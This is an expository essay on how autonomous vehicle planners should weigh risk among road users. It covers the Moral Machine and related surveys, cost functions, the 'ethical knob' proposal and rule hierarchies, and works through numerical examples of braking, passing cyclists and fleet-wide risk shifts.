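Keeling defends trolley cases against the complaint that they leave out probability. He argues that a planner that weighs outcomes by their probability still needs to know what makes an outcome bad, and that simple cases help with that. This argument works for harm and responsibility, but less well for questions that arise only under risk, such as how unlikely a collision with the oncoming driver must be before the planner can ignore it.

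Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, object to programming a car to follow the verdict on a trolley case. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to train the software on crash dilemmas, but the other points out that this training could make the software worse at ordinary driving or lead it into dilemmas more often. Suppose a fleet meets ten dilemmas a year, and the training saves one life in each but raises deaths in other crashes from 500 to 511. The training then causes one more death than it prevents. A programmer who accepts that five lives matter more than one might therefore build a car that hits the five in a few rare situations.

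This argument depends on one kind of training affecting everything else the car does. It is weaker for a planner with a separate emergency module, because engineers can change how the car responds to a dilemma without retraining the rest. Basl and Behrends still think trolley cases can support general principles, which designers should then apply to the whole range of driving.

Keeling agrees with more of this than the titles suggest. He accepts that a car could not follow an algorithm that takes trolley cases as inputs, because its sensors can't supply the information the algorithm would need. He wants engineers to use the cases, alongside other evidence, to work out what matters. The remaining disagreement is about how much the cases can contribute.

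Nyholm criticised the comparison with trolley cases in a 2016 paper with Jilles Smids, but now considers it one useful method among several. He argues that even listing how real crashes differ from trolley cases helps to identify what matters, such as uncertainty and legal responsibility. That is true, but almost any comparison would help in this way. Keeling's motorcyclist example better supports the method because it counts against a specific view.

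### When braking endangers the driver behind

The braking default is meant to spare the car from choosing between victims, but a driver following closely can make that impossible, because braking then risks a rear-end collision. Reed and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Goodall, which found that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suggested that where and when automated vehicles stop at junctions probably contributed.

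The totals in the worked emergency change if another driver is close behind the car. If braking creates a 3 per cent chance that she runs into the car, with a harm of 0.1, her risk is 3 thousandths. This raises the total for braking from 12 to 15 thousandths, above the 14 calculated for swerving. But a swerve would also leave her heading for a fallen cyclist whom she could not see until the car moved out of the way. If that adds more than 1 thousandth to the cyclist's risk, braking has the lower total again.

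The third UN condition protects a vehicle in the target lane from having to brake too hard, but no matching condition protects the vehicle behind in the automated car's own lane. The risk to that vehicle's driver counts only under the first condition, which compares swerving with braking. One defence of this difference is that the law expects her to keep a safe distance, but her passengers have no control over the gap.

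The default also doesn't specify how hard to brake. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and the driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of about 24 metres and will hit it. If it brakes at 5 m/s², she needs only about 9 metres. When the hazard is 45 metres away, the gentler braking is enough, since the front car stops in 40 metres, and full braking would cause an unnecessary crash. Full braking would also cause an unnecessary crash if the front car had mistaken a plastic bag for an obstacle.

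If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the car hits him at 10 metres per second with the gentler braking. With full braking it stops in time, but the driver behind runs into it at a relative speed of about 9 metres per second. If the two cars weigh the same, the crash changes the speed of each by less than 5 metres per second, and seat belts and crumple zones protect the people inside. Hard braking is clearly right here because the injuries would be less serious, but the default was meant to avoid comparing injuries. If the vehicle behind is instead a motorcycle that weighs 300 kg with its rider, the same impact with a 1,500 kg car changes the motorcycle's speed by nearly 8 metres per second. How hard the car brakes then determines which of two unprotected people is put at risk, even if its program contains only an instruction to brake.

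## Criteria set by the public and by the people affected

Even a rule as simple as "brake in your lane" requires somebody to decide how hard the car brakes, and therefore who is most likely to get hurt. Many people think that neither engineers nor philosophers should make the final decision, because everyone on the road has to live with the results. Philosophers have argued about runaway trams since 1967 without agreeing, so they have no settled theory to offer. Their moral judgement may also be no better than other people's. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) cites research that found no evidence that philosophical expertise makes moral judgements less sensitive to the order and wording of the cases.

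There are at least four ways to take other people's views into account. One is to survey many people separately. Another is structured deliberation, in which a smaller group hears evidence and arguments before answering. A third is to let the car's user choose a setting. In the fourth, designers work out what each person in an encounter has reason to want and score trajectories accordingly.

### The Moral Machine

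The largest survey is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw drawings of a car that could not avoid killing one of two groups, and chose which group should die. Each visitor judged 13 randomly composed dilemmas. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

The dilemmas varied nine factors, at least two at a time. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more likely people were to spare characters on one side than on the other, averaged over the scene's other features. A difference of 0.49 means people spared the favoured side about three times in four.

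| Preference | Difference in the probability of being spared |
|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Younger over older | 0.49 |
| Law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| High social status over low | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

Answers also varied by region. People in a group of mainly East Asian countries gave much less weight to youth than people elsewhere, and the preference for sparing people of high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Awad and colleagues thought policymakers should at least know about such differences. Hölzer asks whether manufacturers would then need a different program for each country, and notes that too few Africans took part to form a group of their own.

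These results give little guidance in the worked emergency, where nobody is certain to die and the car must compare risks. If the preference for saving more lives extends to lowering total risk, it favours braking. The two preferences that apply most directly are the weakest in the table, and they conflict. The preference for sparing people outside cars favours the swerve, if cyclists count as pedestrians, while the preference for staying on course favours braking.

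The philosopher John Harris rejected the whole exercise, comparing it to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. He also complained that the website collected snap reactions from uninformed people. Paulo and colleagues reply that philosophers can be wrong as well as majorities, and that a theory of justice should have some connection with what people believe is just. Jean-François Bonnefon, who worked on the experiment, has said that it included social status and fitness partly to show that nobody should follow the results blindly. That warning is sensible, but someone must then decide which preferences to follow.

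### An option to treat people equally

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that some of these preferences arose because the design forced participants to favour one group or the other. In 2020 they reported a survey of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When people had only two options, 96.1 per cent wanted cars to save children over elderly people. When they could also ask for both to be treated equally, 77.3 per cent did so, and 22.2 per cent chose the children.

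The equal option was the only one that didn't mention killing, so some participants may have thought that nobody would die. Bigman and Gray corrected this in a second survey, of 843 Americans, where the third option was to decide whom to kill without considering age. Support for equal treatment fell to 61.1 per cent. Offering equal treatment had a larger effect on preferences about social status. According to Hölzer, it reduced the share of people who preferred to save those of high status from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent. Law-abidingness was the exception, with 53.1 per cent still preferring to spare people who followed the rules.

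Scholars disagree about what the second survey found on saving more lives. In their 2025 book, Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6 per cent wanted to save the larger group and 17.9 per cent wanted equal treatment, and they call the preference for larger groups perhaps the book's most important finding. Hölzer objects that they reversed the figures, since he reads the survey's published supplement as giving 81.6 per cent for equal treatment. But he doesn't mention a note in the 2024 chapter by Paulo and colleagues, which explains that the supplement itself mistakenly reverses the numbers for saving fewer and saving more people, as Bigman confirmed to them.

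The first survey, in which 60 per cent wanted to save more lives and 39.7 per cent chose equal treatment, also supports Paulo and Kirchmair's reading. The new wording made equal treatment less popular in the question about age, so it would be odd if the same change had doubled its popularity in the question about numbers. The majority for saving more lives is therefore probably real, and it remains even when respondents are offered an option that removes most of the support for favouring high status.

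In a reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) of the Moral Machine team cited previously unpublished data from 585,531 people who, after the dilemmas, could use sliders to correct the preferences their answers implied. The middle position meant that a factor should not matter. Paulo and colleagues recount that more than 99 per cent moved at least one slider, but the preferences for saving more lives, younger people and the law-abiding remained strong. The preference for saving people of high status largely disappeared. The sliders are weaker evidence than a fresh question, because people may not want to contradict the choices they have just made.

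"Equal treatment" can also mean different things. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most people who choose it want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics play no part in the decision. But impartiality only excludes some reasons, so the car still needs a rule for deciding what to do, such as choosing at random, alternating between the two sides, or staying on course.

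One study tested impartial rules with 102 people. In each scenario, a car with faulty brakes would kill one of two people, who differed in age, sex or social status. Participants could save either one or choose an impartial rule. They chose the impartial rule 76 per cent of the time when it was inaction, 67 per cent when it was a random choice and 61 per cent when it was alternation. Support for an impartial rule was 90 per cent when the two people differed in sex, 74 per cent when they differed in status and 41 per cent when they differed in age. Most answers to the age dilemma favoured the younger person.

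The popularity of inaction gives some support to staying in lane, although a car with faulty brakes cannot also brake, as the braking default requires. In one of the paper's examples, a car is about to hit a mother and her child and can swerve to spare either one, but not both. Staying on course is impartial but kills both, so inaction cannot be the only rule. The paper suggests first ruling out the option that kills both and then choosing at random. This combination already ranks one rule above another, and the survey didn't measure how people would rank them.

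### Human rights as a tie-breaker

Perhaps governments should not act on some of these preferences. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life and forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of that right. If cars always hit the older of two people, an old man in such a crash would have no chance of survival, however many people had voted for the rule. This objection is strongest against preferences about age, sex and status, and weaker against a preference for staying on course, which doesn't depend on who the people are.

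Paulo and colleagues caution against treating every conflict with the law as proof that a preference is wrong, since democracies change their laws partly in response to what people want, though they accept that new laws must respect constitutional rights. In *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of Australians' preferences, Rafiee (2025) similarly holds that polls can help develop a moral algorithm but cannot determine whether to use it.

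In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair propose combining public preferences with moral theory. They adapt Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, a method that the philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane developed for controversial new technologies. As Hölzer describes it, researchers first collect public preferences and remove the effects of poor survey design, for example by adding an equal-treatment option. They then compare the preferences with moral theories that have survived decades of criticism. A policy has more support the more closely it fits both the preferences and the theories. If the result is unclear, researchers use human rights to decide.

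Paulo and Kirchmair use age as their main example. The Moral Machine found a strong preference for saving the young, but most people in Bigman and Gray's second survey preferred equal treatment. Ethical theories also disagree. Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features, while a utilitarian would favour the young because they have more years to live. Since neither the surveys nor the theories settle the matter, Paulo and Kirchmair turn to the right not to be discriminated against and conclude that the car should ignore age.

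Hölzer notes that the procedure gives no method for balancing preferences against theories, or for choosing among several policies that fit both and violate nobody's rights. He also doubts that human rights add an independent reason, since Kantian ethics had already ruled out discrimination by age. Because the procedure uses rights only as a tie-breaker, they wouldn't block a discriminatory rule backed by a large majority and a respectable theory. If rights are meant to exclude such rules, designers should apply them first, as a constraint on what the public may choose.

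The policy that Paulo and Kirchmair recommend has similar gaps. They want cars to reduce risk above all, but also to save the greatest number, follow traffic rules and limit active interference. In the worked emergency, reducing risk and limiting interference both favour braking. In the earlier variant, where braking exposes the cyclist to 15 thousandths, swerving has the lower total, so reducing risk favours swerving while limiting interference still favours braking. Risk reduction would probably take priority, because Paulo and Kirchmair call it the overarching principle. The surveys don't show whether the public agrees, because they asked about deaths that were certain.

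Deliberation might produce answers that are easier to use. In the small Finnish study described earlier, participants who had to defend their views to one another strongly opposed priorities based on age. A larger group could hear that braking leaves the cyclist with ten of the twelve units of risk, and discuss whether a lower total risk justifies that. Such a discussion would cost far more per participant than a website, and the organisers would have a good deal of influence through their choice of experts and cases.

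### Building a goal function from people's answers

A survey about whole dilemmas shows what people choose but not why. Someone who chooses to save a child might think that children are less able to get out of the way, or that they have lived less of their lives. These reasons favour different people when an agile child and a frail adult are in danger, so a planner based only on the survey choices has no basis for deciding between them.

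Augmented Utilitarianism is an attempt to collect the reasons behind people's moral judgements. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) present it in *Addressing Ethical Challenges in Automated Vehicles* as an alternative to leaving a car's values inside a neural network. They would use learned networks for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, but put the values in an explicit formula that people can read and change. The framework starts from a psychological theory that people's sense of harm depends on who acts, what they do and who suffers, and adds the viewpoint of the person judging the act. It therefore considers more than outcomes, despite its name. Its moral content isn't fixed, because society supplies the values.

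The simplest version of the formula is a weighted sum:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ × uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is a possible state of the world, Aᵢ is one of its attributes, such as physical harm or delay, and uᵢ converts the amount of that attribute into a value. The weight wᵢ expresses how much the attribute matters.

In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) investigated which attributes belong in the formula, starting with a list adapted from medical ethics, where doctors have to allocate scarce treatment. They showed 100 people pairs of traffic scenarios, one with a high probability of harm and one with a low probability. In one high-probability scenario, an empty car's brakes fail as it approaches a cashier and a lawyer on a crossing. Participants rated each attribute's relevance from 1 to 5, explained their answers and could suggest missing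 attributes.

| Attribute | Dangerous scenarios | Ordinary scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Moral responsibility of the person at risk | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

About half of the participants thought the list was incomplete, and the researchers added environmental harm and energy efficiency. The participants were all under 35 and recruited on campus, so their scores don't represent society as a whole. The researchers present the study as a test of the method and leave the choice of attributes to legislators.

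A more basic problem with the method is that a relevance score is not a weight. Suppose an engineer used the ordinary scores as weights in the worked case, multiplying each millionth of risk by 3.91 and each second of delay by 2.37. The close pass would total 46.9 and waiting 59.1, so the car would choose the lower total and squeeze past the cyclist. If the engineer measured delay in minutes instead, waiting would total only 12.5 and the car would wait. The participants' rating of 2.37 for arrival time did not specify a unit. The functions uᵢ are supposed to put everything on a common scale, but the ratings give no information about them.

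Asking people to choose between whole options that differ in both risk and delay would help, because their choices show how much more of one they will accept for less of the other. A follow-up paper, *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), uses discrete choice modelling, a statistical method for estimating weights from such choices. The survey in Geisslinger's dissertation did something similar for principles of risk distribution.

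The difference between the two columns also creates a design problem. Gros and colleagues suggest that the weights may need to change with the danger, so that legality counts for more in ordinary driving and physical harm for more in an emergency. The car would then need to detect when a situation has become dangerous. With a sharp boundary, a tiny change in estimated risk could change all the weights at once and make the car abandon an overtaking manoeuvre halfway through. Changing the weights gradually would avoid this, but the survey had no scenarios of intermediate danger from which to derive the values.

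In the 2024 proposal, the public would revise the attributes as values change, and regulators would check the results against the law. This makes mistakes easier to correct. It also gives considerable power to whoever selects the participants, a task the 2025 paper assigns to a government or legislature.

### The reasons of everyone in the encounter

A national average may poorly reflect what the people on a particular road want at a particular moment. Meaningful human control is another way to involve them. In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a paper for the Dutch roads authority, Santoni de Sio (2016) borrowed the term from the debate on autonomous weapons. He argued that human control can be meaningful without being direct, so it does not necessarily require anyone to hold the wheel.

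Philosophers have since attached two conditions to the idea. The tracking condition requires the vehicle's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, including people outside the vehicle. The tracing condition requires that responsibility for what the vehicle does can be traced to someone who understood the system and their own role in it. A car that drives considerately may meet the first condition but fail the second if nobody can answer for a crash.

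Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turn the tracking condition into a formula for scoring a trajectory T:

S(T) = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ × Σⱼ αᵢⱼ × Fᵢⱼ(T)

Each party i, a person or institution, has one or more reasons j. F measures how well the trajectory satisfies a reason, from 0 to 1, averaged over the trajectory's duration. The α values are the importance each party gives to its own reasons, and the w values are the importance the designer gives to each party. The balance factor B is 1 when all parties have equal weight and falls to 0 if any party has no weight.

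Their test case comes from a real incident in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. As in the group's earlier cyclist example, the parties are a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver who wants to avoid delay and a cyclist who wants enough room. The car can keep following the cyclist or overtake with a small, medium or large gap.

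With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored best and following scored worst. Giving the cyclist more weight made the large-gap pass score best, and giving the policymaker more weight made following score best. Small changes in the weights could change which manoeuvre scored best. The researchers don't endorse breaking the law to overtake, and present the scores as a way to expose the conflict.

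Surprisingly, the method chooses the pass that leaves the cyclist the least room, although it is meant to respect her reasons. The shape of the functions helps to explain this result. Once the driver's patience has run out, the driver's score falls by a factor of e^(−0.2) for every further second, so after ten seconds it is 0.14. The cyclist's score falls by the same factor for every metre by which the car comes too close, so a pass one metre too close lowers it only to 0.82, and only for the few seconds that the pass takes.

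These functions would give the same result in the everyday version of the worked case. Suppose the passenger is patient for 10 of the 20 seconds, the close pass brings the car a metre too near the cyclist for 4 seconds, and a waiting car stays far enough back not to bother her. Over the 20 seconds, the close pass lowers the cyclist's average score from 1 to 0.96, while waiting lowers the passenger's to 0.72. Both options keep the car in its lane, so the policymaker is indifferent. The car would pass closely unless the cyclist's score had nearly eight times the weight of the passenger's. Averaging over time makes a brief danger look small, which is a good reason to use the highest risk at any moment instead, as Geisslinger and colleagues do.

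The balance factor doesn't prevent this. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number and cannot change which one comes first. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the published formula gives a factor of about 0.40 (the paper reports 0.487, apparently because of a missing division). A designer could give the cyclist a weight of 0.001, and the car would still choose a trajectory, almost ignoring her. A regulator who compares different sets of weights can use the factor as a warning. To protect the cyclist on the road, the planner would need a minimum score for each party. The same group's supervision framework uses such minimums to decide when a new plan is needed.

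The cyclist's reasons in the formula are also ones that Suryana and colleagues attributed to her. They based the functions partly on studies of how cyclists and drivers behave, but acknowledge that real people may see things differently. A police officer, for example, might regard crossing a solid line as simply illegal, whereas the formula deducts a little for each metre. The method also gives the driver's wish to save time the same standing as the cyclist's safety, which people who believe in claims would reject whatever the weights.

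*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a dissertation that includes this framework, reports interviews with experts on automated driving, who described reasons that depend on context and on one another. Such reasons are hard to express in a fixed function for each party. In simulator experiments, data on driving behaviour captured some aspects of tracking but could not show whether anyone was responsible in the way that tracing requires. One proposition accompanying the dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control."

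### A setting chosen by the user

A manufacturer could let the user decide instead of estimating what people want. In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" for unavoidable crashes. Its settings range from giving priority to other people to giving priority to the passengers, and the middle setting treats everyone's life as equally important. The manufacturer must make sure that the car follows the setting, and the user is responsible for choosing it.

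The idea fits the way some legal systems treat emergencies. Paulo and colleagues describe an ancient case in which two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one, and the second pushes the first off. Under German law his act is illegal, but the courts would excuse him because it is too much to ask people to sacrifice themselves. On a conservative reading, the excuse covers only decisions made by the person whose life is in danger, so a passenger could perhaps use it but a programmer could not. The passenger, however, sets the knob calmly before the journey, facing no particular danger, so much of the reason for excusing the sailor does not apply.

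The main objection is that the knob lets buyers shift risk to people who have no say. Suppose a similar setting applied in everyday driving and multiplied both the passenger's risk and the passenger's delay. With a penalty of 0.4 for each second of delay, the car in the worked case waits behind the cyclist when everyone counts equally. If the passenger sets his own interests to count for 20 per cent more, waiting scores 13 and the close pass 12.2. The car chooses the lower score and squeezes past, which raises the risk to the cyclist, who has no such setting, from 1 to 10 millionths.

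Letting people choose their car's setting could leave even car users worse off. Suppose that each person who picks the selfish setting cuts their own risk by 1 unit and adds a total of 3 units to other people's. If everyone picks it, the average person bears 2 more units of risk. Yet nobody gains by switching back alone, because they would lose their own protection and still face the risk from everyone else's cars. The surveys on buying harm-minimising cars suggest that many people would pick the selfish setting.

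A regulator could respond by allowing only settings that favour other people, reasoning that passengers may give up their own safety. In the worked emergency, however, counting the passenger's risk at half makes the car swerve, as it did when the discount was for responsibility. The passenger has accepted the extra risk to protect the cyclist, but the swerve raises the oncoming driver's risk by the same amount without his consent. A child in the back seat would also be put at greater risk without having agreed to it.

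## What is lost when one total decides

An ethical knob changes how much each person's interests count, but the planner still adds up the costs and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. Critics of cost functions often object to the adding itself. If the weights are finite, enough small gains to some people can outweigh a serious danger to someone else.

### Many small gains against one danger

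Suppose that in the everyday version of the worked case, the oncoming car is too near for a wide pass, so the planner must either pass the cyclist closely or wait for 20 seconds. With one passenger, the delay adds 10 to the total for waiting, which comes to 13. With four people in the car, each losing 20 seconds, the total for waiting is 43 (if the passenger's risk figure covers all four). The car then makes any close pass with a total risk below 43. If the car's occupants together and the oncoming driver each account for 1 millionth, the cyclist's own risk could reach almost 41 millionths before the car waited, compared with 11 when there was one passenger. A ceiling of 8 millionths per person rules out the close pass in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how many people would be delayed.

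Giving the cyclist's risk a larger weight only raises the number of passengers needed for the total to favour the close pass. With a weight of w on her risk and n passengers, the original close pass totals 10w + 2 and waiting totals w + 2 + 10n, so the car passes once n exceeds 0.9w. At a weight of 1,000, it would take more than 900 passengers. No car carries that many, so a large enough weight would prevent this particular close pass in practice, but the formula still doesn't guarantee a limit on her risk. How often that matters depends on the weights engineers choose and on what else they include in the sum.

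Some published figures are worrying because they give a small risk of hitting a pedestrian the same weight as an inconvenience. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, reproduces a table from Google's patent on changing lanes to see round a lorry. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, which multiply to a penalty of 1. A 10 per cent chance of losing the camera's present view, with a magnitude of 10, has the same penalty. Interfering with a planned right turn has a penalty of 50, the same as a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. Goodall cautions that the magnitudes are only examples and that a working system might use others.

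Reward functions used in training involve similar trades. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates, for several published functions, the crash rate at which driving scores no better than safely staying put. If each kilometre earned 1 point and each collision deducted 100, for example, that rate would be one collision every 100 kilometres. Even under the most cautious of the published functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 would score better by driving than by staying put.

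The paper suggests starting with a small collision weight and raising it gradually to its true value as the network learns. But engineers have little guidance on what that value is. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that existing safety standards, including ISO 26262, don't define safety in a way that a designer could use to write a reward function.

The objection to adding up small benefits is that it can trade one person's safety for other people's time. Someone who crosses a busy road to save a minute trades her own safety for her own time, which is not objectionable in the same way. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in severe pain under equipment in a television station while a huge audience watches a football match. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought the station must free him however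 many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what he suffers.

A supporter of totals can deny that the cases are alike, because the technician's pain is certain and the cyclist faces only a small risk. But that risk adds up. If one car passes her on each of 250 working days, and each pass carries a risk of 41 millionths, she bears a risk of about 1 per cent over the year, while other people get all the saved time.

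### Small shifts over many trips

A total, by definition, leaves out who bears the risk. Whether this matters morally is open to argument, and the best examples come from ordinary driving.

*Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, a Google patent, describes software that sets a sideways distance from each nearby road user and weights those distances to choose a path. The software leaves more room for large lorries, cyclists and pedestrians than for slow cars. Goodall considers a car travelling between a lorry and a small car. The car moves towards the small car to maximise overall safety, presumably because a crash with it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, this shifts some crashes from lorry drivers to drivers of small cars, without anyone's consent. Goodall thinks this seems unfair, though the public might accept it if the manufacturer explained and justified how the software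 apportions risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car in the middle of its lane has a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting a small car on one side and the same chance of hitting a lorry on the other. Moving ten centimetres towards the small car raises the chance of hitting it by a tenth and lowers the chance of hitting the lorry by a fifth. In one encounter, the small car's driver would not notice the extra risk of 1 in 100 million. Over a billion encounters, collisions with small cars rise from 100 to 110 and collisions with lorries fall from 100 to 80. A planner that counted only total collisions would make the move because the total falls from 200 to 190, even though more small cars would be hit.

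*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) describes a car that merely tries to avoid casualties as an implicit ethical agent. Such a car cannot choose when every trajectory is likely to hurt somebody. That situation is normal across a whole fleet, because each car must take some position in the lane, and cars driving in any position will eventually hurt somebody.

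Human drivers also favour one side of the lane, but they differ from one another. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, warn that a fleet repeats the same choice everywhere, so the same groups may keep getting the larger share of risk. Investigators would find this hard to detect because no single manoeuvre looks discriminatory. Risk could also depend on income. If courts base damages on lost earnings, a manufacturer that wanted to keep its expected liability constant could make its cars drive more carefully in richer districts. Goodall describes a less deliberate way this could happen. If cars keep a longer gap behind vehicles that do more damage in a crash, which tend to be heavy, drivers of small, cheap cars could end up in more of the collisions. These are predictions, and neither paper reports a fleet that behaves this way.

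Many people seem willing to have a car divide small risks according to how many people are on each side. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users, using a slider with 99 steps. The middle position gave the lowest chance of any collision, and a collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from the side with more people, by about two steps for each one-point rise in the ratio of people between the two sides. They did much the same when they imagined riding in the self-driving car.

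Participants gave a lone cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. As the number of people in the other car rose, they moved the self-driving car towards the cyclist. This supports a planner that counts lives, at least when every collision is fatal, as the instructions specified. It is weaker evidence about real roads, where a cyclist is more likely to die than a person in a car.

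### Helmets and seat belts

A planner that minimises harm can also penalise people for protecting themselves. Goodall imagined a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. If the collision would do a harm of 0.4 to the rider with the helmet and 0.6 to the other, the planner gets the lower total by hitting the rider with the helmet. For the same reason, it would steer towards the vehicle with the better safety rating, so, as Goodall puts it, "those who paid for safety are targeted".

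Critics say that programming cars to hit motorcyclists who wear helmets would be unfair and would discourage people from wearing them. A motorcyclist writing in Zócalo Public Square, an American online magazine, says they might stop wearing a helmet if cars were programmed this way. The article also cites a government estimate that helmets reduce deaths by 22 to 42 per cent, which suggests that stopping would usually be a mistake. If a helmet cuts the chance of dying in a crash by that much, targeting would have to raise the rider's number of crashes by about 28 to 72 per cent to cancel the benefit. Cars surely have to choose between two motorcyclists too rarely to cause such an increase.

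Riders might still give up helmets because of a frightening news story, whatever the odds, so the worry about incentives is reasonable. But nobody has measured the effect, and a planner designed to minimise harm over the years could account for it by ignoring helmets. The unfairness complaint is harder to answer, because it would remain even if every rider kept wearing a helmet.

Furey and Hill give a similar example with seat belts in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* (2020). A car that cannot stop is heading for a vehicle whose passenger isn't wearing a seat belt, but it could swerve into one whose passenger is. Swerving would save the most lives, but it seems immoral to them because it discourages people from being careful. They conclude that no simple rule will work and recommend an "ugly disjunctive rule", which lists different instructions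 for different kinds of case.

In the example, the passenger wearing a seat belt is also the one the car must turn towards. Many people object to turning a threat onto someone who was safe, whether or not she is wearing a seat belt. A better test would put the belted passenger straight ahead and the unbelted one to the side. If people still wanted the car to turn, their reason would be the seat belt.

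Goodall suggests that designers might exclude some information, such as whether a rider wears a helmet, from the decision. A car that chose at random between the two riders would cause an average harm of 0.5 instead of 0.4. Most people would probably accept the extra harm, because otherwise the car would hit one rider for taking the precaution of wearing a helmet.

### Predictability and explanation

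If the planner gives a cyclist's risk double weight and wide passes are impossible, a car with one passenger waits behind her, because waiting totals 14 and squeezing past totals 22. With two passengers, waiting totals 24, so the car squeezes past. The cyclist cannot tell which to expect, because a car with one passenger looks much like a car with two. Lim and Taeihagh see a wider problem in manufacturers programming different preferences, because road users may then misjudge what a car will do and crashes may become more likely.

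This loss of predictability is plausible but unmeasured, and other criteria can cause it too. With a risk ceiling of 8 millionths, the car passes at 7.9 and waits at 8.1, and the cyclist cannot see that difference either. Predictability is a better argument for simple, visible rules, such as always leaving 1.5 metres, than for replacing a total with a ranking of estimated risks.

Cost functions allow one kind of explanation that large neural networks do not. Goodall points out that after a crash, investigators could ask for the car's calculations, trace the decision back to the figures behind it and adjust any that seem wrong.

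An injured person may want a justification as well as a calculation. In the emergency, the manufacturer could tell the cyclist that the total risk to the three people was 12 thousandths if the car braked and 14 thousandths if it swerved. She might disagree, but the calculation compared her safety only with other people's safety. In the everyday case, the manufacturer would have to tell her that the car endangered her because four people were each about to lose 20 seconds. The figures would be just as easy to trace, but it's hard to see why she should accept the reason. On this argument, a decision based on a total is easier to defend to the people it harms when the total leaves out convenience.

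### Writing a duty as a cost

A defender of cost functions can accept all of these complaints and still let one total decide. If the car must not expose anyone to a risk above 8 millionths, the designer can add a penalty of 1,000 to any trajectory that does. If the car must not steer towards riders because they wear helmets, the designer can use the same harm figure for every rider. The designer can penalise anything a duty forbids, and philosophers call this kind of rewriting consequentialising.

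For a finite set of options, large enough weights will always reproduce the choice made by ranking the criteria. A weight on the top criterion is large enough if it exceeds the largest difference between options on everything below that criterion, divided by the smallest nonzero difference on the criterion itself. In the emergency, the options differ by 8 in the cyclist's risk and by 10 in everyone else's, which gives the familiar threshold of 10/8, or 1.25. With several ranks, the designer sets the weights in order from the lowest rank to the highest.

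However, the weight must work in every scene the car will meet. The penalty of 1,000 for breaking the ceiling is large enough with 100 passengers, when the close pass totals 1,012 and waiting totals 1,003. It is too small with 101 passengers, because waiting then totals 1,013, which is more than the close pass.

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid this by making each rule pass or fail. N rules then allow only 2ᴺ combinations, however many trajectories there are. The score, where higher is better, is

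R = Σ (aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ × step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ / N)

Here i is a rule's place in the ranking, with 1 the most important, and a is any number above 2. The term ρᵢ is the margin by which a trajectory meets rule i. It is negative if the trajectory breaks the rule, and must lie between −a/2 and a/2. The step function is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With three rules and a at 2.01, meeting the first, second and third rules adds about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 to the score, respectively. A trajectory that meets only the first rule therefore scores at least 2.07 more on these terms than one that meets only the other two. The second part of the formula, the average margin, can change this difference by at most 2.01, so it never overturns the ranking.

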